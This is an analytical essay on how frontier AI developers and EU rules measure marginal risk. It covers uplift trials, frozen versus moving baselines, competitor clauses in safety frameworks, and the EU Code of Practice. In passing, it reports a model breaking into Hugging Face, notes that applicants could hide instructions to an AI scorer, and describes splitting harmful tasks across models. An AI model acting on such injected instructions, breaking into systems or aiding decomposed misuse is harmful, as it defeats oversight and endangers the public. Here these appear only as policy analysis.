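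In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect uplift to risk. They asked 77 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology, for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a future laboratory trial in which 5% of participants succeeded without AI models and 25% succeeded with them. A fivefold uplift therefore only slightly more than doubled the median forecast.

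This is plausible because the definition includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which novice uplift would hardly affect. If novices accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, multiplying their share by five would give exactly 0.7%. But the increase is 0.4 percentage points, four times the $\delta$ of 0.1% in the earlier worked example. Whoever sets the margin for an uplift trial needs an estimate like this to know which $m$ corresponds to the permitted $\delta$, and that estimate comes from judgement. The same forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to succeed in the real trial, about five times the share who did.

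Severity is even harder to measure. A trial with novices tests whether a model could help more people make something already known. It provides little evidence about whether the model could help an expert team develop something more harmful, and according to METR's post, trials of expert teams are likely to be substantially harder to run. Most of the risk a model adds could come from helping a few experts, even if a trial finds no uplift for novices.

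### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

Uplift trials need a task that graders can score, and an organisation replacing an existing process with AI may not have one. Chen and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, note that organisations sometimes withhold correct answers even when these would be easy to collect, for example because they don't want anyone to measure their staff's performance.

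The MARIA method compares the old and new systems in three ways that don't require knowing the correct answers. Predictability is whether a system gives the same output when someone runs it again or rewords the input. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. "Interaction dominance" is how well each system does in simple games against the other, such as trying to change the other's stated beliefs. One system ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither system meets that standard, the method treats them as incomparable.

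Chen and colleagues applied the first two comparisons to an organisation in which two people score each application and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. They examined the effect of replacing one of the two scorers with a language model. The model's scores were stable over ten runs, but they differed systematically from the human scores, and the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Using the model also introduced a new weakness, because an applicant could hide instructions to it in a document.

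These results show where the two processes differ, but not which is right. A reviewer can be consistent by making the same mistake every time, and low agreement with human reviewers could mean that the model is worse or that the humans share a bias. MARIA also assumes that the existing process is tolerable and that the AI introduces no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. The second assumption excludes some of the added risk that a marginal criterion is meant to limit. It may be safe enough for reviewing grant applications, where a person can correct a bad decision later, but a poor one for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

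## Choosing the baseline

When a language model replaces one of two human scorers, the obvious baseline is the two humans. A general-purpose model usually replaces nothing in particular, so its developer has to decide what to compare it with. Until the developer decides, "adds little risk" has no definite meaning. Koessler and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that for many AI risks it was unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'.

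### One model, four verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and the harm is a mass-casualty attack within a year. Attackers use whichever tool helps them most, and a second tool gives them no further help. The chance of an attack is 0.10% if they have only the tools of 2021, 0.25% with the best models of 2023, 0.45% with the developer's previous model, and 0.90% with the least safeguarded model now on the market. The new model on its own would make the chance 0.50% with its safeguards and 0.95% without them. The permitted increase $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points.

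| Baseline | Risk without the new model | Risk with it | Added risk (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.40 | fails unless better safeguards cut the 0.50% to 0.20% |
| Best models of 2023 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.25 | fails unless better safeguards cut the 0.50% to 0.35% |
| Developer's previous model | 0.45% | 0.50% | 0.05 | passes, but only with its safeguards |
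| Least safeguarded current model | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0 | passes even without safeguards |

The model is the same in every row, but the maximum risk it is allowed to create rises from 0.20% in the first row to 1.00% in the last.

The last row does not show that releasing the new model lowers the risk by 0.40 points. The new model's 0.50% is lower than the rival's 0.90%, but the rival's model is still available and attackers will go on using it.

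People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the baseline. The risk is 0.90% whether or not the developer releases the model. Withholding the model because it fails when compared with the tools of 2021 would therefore prevent no attacks, but releasing it because it passes when compared with the rival would leave the risk at nine times what it was with the tools of 2021.

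### The candidates

Human performance is a natural baseline when an AI system does a job that people already do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses this baseline for the evaluation of tenders. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower for a human evaluator paired with an AI system than for two human evaluators. That difference amounts to less than one of the 200 cases, so it is better evidence that the two pairings are about equally consistent than that the pairing with AI is more consistent.

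For misuse, a human baseline can be badly misleading. A model that only matches an expert virologist adds little to what expert virologists can do, but hardly any attackers have an expert virologist to help them. Anthropic therefore treats human-level ability as the warning sign. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a model that could substitute for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

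Another possible baseline is the set of tools that existed before modern AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because it assumes unlimited access, this baseline is somewhat stronger than what a real novice would have had in 2021, which makes the threshold a little harder to reach.

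Besides a date, a baseline needs to specify the scale of the harm, the kind of attacker and the cost. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. So a weapon that a government laboratory could make in 2021 can still count as new if a model enables a novice to make it.

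Anthropic's policy of July 2026 uses a later date than OpenAI's. A footnote to its threshold for novel weapons defines the baseline as a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two dates, so any help they gave attackers counts as added risk under OpenAI's baseline but is already part of Anthropic's.

The developer's own previous model is the most convenient baseline, because the developer can run the same tests on both models. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute, which compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version before release. With this baseline, however, nobody has to account again for the risk the previous model added. This is a known problem with medical devices that regulators clear by comparison with earlier ones.

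The remaining candidates come from the current market, where the most capable model is often not the least safeguarded one. An attacker may get more help from a mediocre model that answers every question than from an excellent one that refuses. A developer that compares its model only with the most capable rival could overestimate the added risk if a less capable model with no safeguards already gives attackers as much help as the developer's model would.

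### What the policies say

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes "the most risk-enabling models already available", so it moves as new models are released, while a pre-AI baseline stays frozen. The term "pre-AI" is loose, because a baseline set in 2023 may include GPT-4.

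The wording of five frameworks shows the inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found in their review of developers' policies. The last three rows come from frameworks published in 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes them.

| Developer | What it compares a model with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "tools available in 2021" | frozen |
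| Anthropic | "the best AI models as of 2023" | frozen |
| Microsoft | available tools and information, including current open-weight models | moving |
| Meta | existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | moving |
| Amazon | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | undated, probably moving |

The table makes the first two companies look more consistent than they are. Anthropic's footnote naming 2023 applies only to novel weapons. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and it specifies no year. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic measured marginal risk against other developers' systems, a baseline that shifts as those systems change.

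OpenAI also mixes baselines in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sorts models into tiers of biological and chemical risk. Tier 1 is for models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", a baseline with no date. Tier 2 is for models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As search engines build in more AI, a model's advantage over them shrinks but its advantage over the tools of 2021 does not, so the same model could eventually fit both descriptions.

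In cybersecurity, the *Preparedness Framework* sets the High threshold at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. Read literally, only the first such model could reach this threshold, because the bottlenecks would no longer exist afterwards. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, but specifying a baseline date would have ruled it out. The Critical threshold avoids the problem by describing an ability, which is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help. Testing for this ability doesn't require a baseline, but the result doesn't show how much risk the model adds.

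OpenAI may soon change the wording. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document in May 2026. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. If OpenAI replaces 2021 with a later year, or with "currently available tools", a model could drop below the High threshold without becoming less dangerous.

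Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first recommendation takes almost no effort, and developers have no good reason to ignore it. The last is much more demanding because it requires an estimate of total risk and a limit for it, which a marginal criterion doesn't provide.

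### Frozen and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice as one between "static historical standards", which developers fix at a date such as 2023 and never adjust, and "marginal risk assessments", which measure what a model adds to the current ecosystem. This is a narrower use of "marginal" than usual, since subtracting the risk of 2023 is also a comparison with a baseline. But the Forum has a reason to separate them. The risk in a past year is a constant, so one can move it to the other side of the inequality:

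$$R(\text{with}) - R(2021) \le \delta \quad\text{is the same as}\quad R(\text{with}) \le R(2021) + \delta$$

If $R(\text{with})$ covers every system now in use, the rule on the right is an absolute limit on total risk. In the example, the limit would be 0.20%, but total risk is already 0.90%, so even a harmless model would fail. OpenAI's wording avoids this because it compares the tools of 2021 with the same tools plus one new model. Its rule works more like a limit on attributed risk, which doesn't cap the total.

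Even in this weaker form, a frozen baseline keeps the growth in one developer's models visible. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if, for several months, it makes a generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Suppose research speed doubles every year. Research would then be four times as fast as in 2024 by 2026 and eight times as fast by 2027, crossing the threshold between those years. If the baseline were instead the previous year, research would always be twice as fast and would never cross the threshold.

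Anthropic also avoids a moving baseline for this risk. It checks whether the rate of progress has doubled relative to both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Years in which AI has already sped up the research therefore can't raise the baseline.

Frozen baselines have disadvantages that get worse as they age. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, the risk of a biological attack may rise above its 2021 level even if no model helps anyone, and subtracting the 2021 risk from the current risk would wrongly attribute the increase to AI. The comparison also becomes harder to test. Researchers running an uplift trial today can forbid the control group to use chatbots, but they can't easily give it the internet of 2021, without AI-written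 pages or AI answers in the search results.

The more serious objection to a frozen baseline is that it counts harms a developer can no longer prevent, because another company's model already gives attackers the same help. The Forum warns that static standards could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to such standards unless they apply industry-wide. The Forum's members are the companies that would face this disadvantage, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is reasonable.

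Comparing risk with a moving baseline shows what the decision would change, but the baseline rises as newly accepted systems become part of it. The Forum calls this "risk creep", where many small increases, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could then rise across the industry undetected. A careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone at once by releasing a dangerous model.

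These objections mostly concern different uses of the number. A frozen baseline is better for tracking how far risk has risen, while a moving one is better for judging whether withholding a particular model would help. A developer could report both with little extra work, since both require testing the same new model. It could also update an old baseline without hiding anything if it published results against both the old and new baseline years.

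### Which way the comparison pushes

The choice of comparator also determines whether safety tends to improve or decline. GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), the European transport principle that compares a new system with the state of the art, tends to improve safety. "Globally" means overall, so a new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in others.

If three existing signalling systems have four, two and one dangerous failures per million hours, GAMAB allows a new system at most one. If a manufacturer then builds a system with half a failure per million hours, that rate becomes the limit for the next system. Safety requirements therefore tighten easily under GAMAB and seldom loosen.

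If manufacturers could instead compare themselves with the *least* safe system in service, each new system could have four failures per million hours. An operator who ignored the rule and installed a system with nine would raise the allowance to nine for everybody. Under GAMAB, that system would not change the allowance. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Yet several AI developers have clauses that allow roughly this.

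The developers' reasoning has some basis, because attackers can choose the least safeguarded model, whereas passengers don't look for the most dangerous train. There is a partial precedent in biosecurity, where Williams and colleagues note that people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus, although these laboratories operate under much stricter oversight than AI developers do. The reasoning fails for accidents such as harmful medical advice, which become more common as more people use poorly safeguarded models.

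GAMAB would be demanding for AI. The new model in the example carries a risk of 0.50%, against 0.45% for its predecessor, so it would fail a rule that permits no increase. More capable models tend to be more dangerous with the same safeguards, so the developer would have to improve the safeguards enough to offset every dangerous gain in capability. Even that would not guarantee an acceptable risk, because if the best existing model is too dangerous, an equally dangerous new model still passes, and it may also bring in new users.

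The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. This would resemble GAMAB if "baseline" means the strictest safeguards in use, but would require almost nothing if it means the weakest. Even the stricter version would let risk rise, because it compares only safeguards, and the same safeguards can leave more risk on a more capable model.

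## Developers' clauses about competitors' models

The earliest safety frameworks contained almost nothing about competitors. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework, and at least six of them judged their own models partly against competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Some of the six have a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor's comparable model has weaker ones. Others include the comparison in the threshold for whether a model needs safeguards at all.

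### Anthropic's emergency exception, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. Its example of such an emergency was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody intervened, and AI would help with the intervention.

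In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a much broader clause, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The new clause applied if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed "a serious risk for the world". The earlier clause had required the rival to be malicious or on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Under the new clause, Anthropic could lower its own required safeguards because it would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

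The justification changed along with the wording. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because its AI could help avert a disaster. The 2024 clause used a marginal criterion with a moving baseline, under which Anthropic could loosen them if its AI added little risk, even if the AI helped no one.

The clause could also apply before the rival's model existed, because the rival only had to be "on track to imminently pass" the threshold. In that case the added risk may not be small, as in the earlier example of a model released six months before a rival's.

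### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", and that safety experts were split over the version that replaced it in April 2025. Section 4.3 of that version, headed "Marginal risk", covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in the same capability area, provided that it:

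- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, particularly the last one, which OpenAI included to avoid a race to the bottom. But the last condition is easy to meet when a rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards stop 10% of attempted attacks and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 11% and still be more protective. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the first condition, in which OpenAI has not quantified "meaningfully".

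Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without section 4.3. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One of the four factors it considers under section 4.2 is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group can rely on "any public evidence" of those companies' safeguards, a much lower standard than the rigorous confirmation in section 4.3. It could conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient because a rival's are poor. This would not count as an adjustment under section 4.3, so OpenAI would not have to announce it.

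The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 may change these sections. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for its newest systems. The immediate causes, neither of which concerns rivals' safeguards, were the hacking ability of its Astra model and another unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

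OpenAI was still using its existing framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At the end of that month, OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety cases. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers containment, monitoring and protection against misuse, from research to release. It remains unclear whether the new framework will keep section 4.3.

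### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

A line in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, omits that line but still allows the company to lower its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This clause is narrower than OpenAI's because it concerns protection of the weights. The reasoning for it is fairly strong, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download.

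Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison at an earlier step. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read strictly, this is the "but for" test. As with the asbestos mines, neither of two equally dangerous models would meet it, because the catastrophe could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

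Microsoft and Amazon also use their moving baselines at this step, but Microsoft's comparison is one part of a broader assessment that includes safeguards and social conditions.

A comparison with competitors' models is harder for outsiders to notice when it is built into the threshold than when it is in a competitor clause. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards under section 4.3, it has to announce this. If a rival's release keeps a Meta model below the critical threshold, the stricter safeguards never apply, so Meta has no reduction to announce.

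One company's decision can affect another's. Meta also weighs the benefits of models below its critical threshold, which may make it more willing to release them with light safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that compare their models with Meta's could lower their own safeguards in response.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic describes the old one as a commitment to make the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. This description leaves out the old policy's clause about competitors, which was in a footnote. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause had made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

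Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it calls ASL-3. Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights is now only in the second. The company also dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

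Williams and Freund describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors' were weaker. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both arrangements would lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing. When it doesn't know, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

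An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would require Anthropic to do more.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
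| Strong evidence shows that all competitors at or near that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The third commitment resembles GAMAB, the European transport principle, because it compares Anthropic with the best existing practice instead of the worst. It is weaker than GAMAB because Anthropic need only make an effort, and only when the cost is comparable.

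The commitments to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one developer is careless. Suppose three companies have highly capable models, but only two can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and not all its competitors would have strong safety measures. This situation worries Anthropic most, and it is probably the most dangerous possibility.

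"Highly capable" is also a very demanding standard. A model qualifies by crossing Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.4, from July 2026, clarified that a dramatic speed-up from AI tools does not count if overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic has stated explicitly since April 2026 that it can still pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

### The argument against pausing alone

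OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that a rival's poorly protected model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Anthropic goes further, claiming that a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe. While that developer worked on its safeguards, others would keep training and releasing models and take the lead, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models, and it would lose influence over how the industry develops. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because the total risk depends on what all the developers do. It adds that the situation has not yet arisen.

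When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained why it no longer expected others to join in. It had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Governments meanwhile prioritized economic growth and competitiveness. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to implement alone. RAND, an American research institute, considers the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

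Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also argues against committing in advance to pause alone. Some companies, he says, are close behind the leaders and would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A pause could signal danger, but he expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist. He also thinks a company that proposes a general halt is more credible while it leads than after it has fallen behind. Finally, he says rigid commitments distort judgement, because staff who know that crossing a threshold would stop the company's work have a reason to conclude that no model has crossed it.

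Karnofsky thinks a developer could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but that nobody can specify those circumstances well enough beforehand to make a good commitment.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on a quantity that is very hard to estimate. Suppose a careful developer's next model would add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Suppose also that staying at the frontier lets the developer cut the risk from everybody else's models by $x$ points, through its research and its influence on standards. The net added risk is then

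$$0.3 - x$$

With a permitted increase of 0.1 points, the developer should continue if $x$ is at least 0.2 and stop otherwise. An uplift trial may help estimate the 0.3, but no trial measures $x$. Most of the people best placed to estimate $x$ work for the developer, which has a strong commercial reason to continue.

The argument also justifies continued development much better than it justifies weak safeguards. A company that paused for a year might well lose its lead, but using a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens would put it at far less of a disadvantage. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

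OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 also suggests that a leading company can accept noticeable delay and expense alone. According to Constantin, it paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also began requiring a new kind of monitoring, which takes about 20% more computing, for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The pause shows that developers sometimes slow down without waiting for an agreement, though it was too short to show what would happen after a year.

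### What a developer must establish about a rival

A developer that lowers its safeguards because of a rival relies on facts about a model it didn't build. Williams and colleagues break the judgement about that model into three steps. They found no explanation in the companies' frameworks of how each company would carry out these steps.

The developer must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, which is difficult even for its own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A developer usually knows less about a rival's model, and may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own. Companies can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

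Next, the developer must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider may not discover all of them by questioning the model. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods, so the absence of a particular technique doesn't prove that a rival's protection is weaker. Developers apparently lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

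Finally, the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It has to decide how large an increase counts as meaningful, then work out which safeguards it can relax and by how much.

If a developer has an 80% chance of being right at each step, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right at all three. The errors are also likely to be biased, because a company under competitive pressure saves money if it overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is a sensible response to both problems, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

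### When the risk of misuse would stay the same

Even perfect information about the rival would not settle the third step. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay unchanged when a developer lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's. They call the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

How much risk a developer adds by dropping its safeguards depends on how many attackers already know about a rival's unprotected model. An attacker may use a famous model without realising that an obscure one would answer the questions it refuses. Suppose fifty people a year want to carry out an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success if a model helps and none otherwise. If only thirty know about the rival's model, the yearly risk of at least one successful attack is 2.96%. If the famous model's developer drops its safeguards, all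 fifty get help and the risk rises to 4.88%. Even if 48 of the fifty already knew about the rival's model, the change would add 0.19 percentage points, nearly twice the permitted increase of 0.1.

Williams and colleagues think attackers can probably switch between models easily in most cases. The main exception is a move from a closed model to an open-weight one, because the attacker may need suitable hardware and the skill to run it. Some attackers will give up, so not all of the risk from the closed model's users moves to the open-weight model.

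**Attackers gain nothing from using both models.** On this point, Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). An attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful task to a capable model with good safeguards, and the simple but openly harmful parts to a weaker model without them. Together, the two models can do what neither would do alone.

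Jones and colleagues' result creates two problems for a competitor clause. A developer that tests a rival's model only by itself can miss harm that attackers could cause by combining it with the developer's own model. Lowering the safeguards on the stronger model can also add risk even when the weaker model has no safeguards, because attackers can then give the stronger model the parts of a task that are both difficult and openly harmful.

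The conditions are most plausible for skilled attackers, who follow new releases and can run any model they like, and least plausible for novices, who are the concern of many biological and chemical thresholds. The conditions apply only to misuse, because accidents and loss of control do not depend on which model an attacker chooses.

A developer that lowers its safeguards may also face legal trouble. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. This gives developers some reason not to use their clauses, but it could also discourage them from acknowledging a danger in the first place.

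### How critics received Anthropic's third version

Williams and Freund, who both worked on GovAI's October analysis, at first viewed version 3 rather negatively. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after studying version 3.

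In their view, Anthropic had three options once it concluded that it could not meet its future requirements alone. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and invoke the competitor clause, which would reward it for arguing that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option. They also value the new public safety goals and regular risk reports, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress. They think whether the change is good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

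They are relatively calm about the lost commitment partly because they never expected Anthropic to keep it, though others did. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Some critics also accuse the company of breaking a promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples, and that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. But whichever account of the original promise is right, a policy gives outsiders little protection if its author can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome.

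Some critics also reject the division of developers into careful and careless ones. They argue that a company is reckless too if it gives up its restrictions to keep pace with a reckless competitor. This is a good reply to any company that treats its own caution as a permanent trait. It doesn't fully answer the collective action argument, since a company can move as fast as its competitors and still have better safeguards, but it means that the company has to keep showing that its safeguards are better.

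Another objection is that at least one developer should have to prove its risk is low, because otherwise nobody will regard such proof as normal practice. Karnofsky's own experience lends this some support, as he has found that governments are much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company does. If so, a law requiring all companies to pause will be harder to pass if none of them promises to pause.

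Critics also complain that Anthropic treats political will as outside its influence when the company helps to shape it. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point. They accept that the collective action problem is real and that Anthropic has taken some steps towards regulation in a difficult political climate. But they argue that if only rules that bind every developer can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for such rules.

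## How laws and codes word the test

Some rules already bind every large developer, but none sets an acceptable level of risk. The European Union tells developers of the most advanced models to set acceptance criteria and keep to them. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear what this means in practice. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. But the Act is binding, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests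 for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The EU's acceptance test

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires each signatory to write "systemic risk acceptance criteria". These must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities or safeguards that attackers get around.

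Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include withdrawing the model.

This is an absolute criterion in form, and the phrase "stemming from the model" suggests that it applies to attributed risk. But the Code doesn't set a limit. One signatory could decide that a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable and another could choose 1%. Neither would have to use a number, because the Code accepts risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". The AI Office can object to a poor justification, but it can't cite a limit in the Code that the developer has exceeded.

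The definitions also imply comparisons. The Code describes the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but gives no baseline for measuring the change. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare, partly because their baselines differ.

The Act's definition of systemic risk has a moving baseline, because the risk must be specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Taken literally, this means a model could stop posing systemic risk when better models come out, even if it is as dangerous as before. In practice the Act also uses a fixed threshold, which CSET gives as more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training and which doesn't rise as models improve.

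### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model

The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that resembles one already known to be safe. A model can serve as this "safe reference model" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
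- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its capabilities, design and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two models would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard a small gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

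A developer whose model qualifies can skip outside evaluation before release and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access afterwards. It can also be excused from updating its report every six months and from publishing a summary. But it still has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, so the marginal comparison reduces scrutiny without replacing the absolute criterion.

A rival's closed model would rarely work as the reference, because the Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, but about other models only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. The third condition matters even more, because developers' competitor clauses apply when a rival's model is dangerous, and a dangerous model can't be a safe reference.

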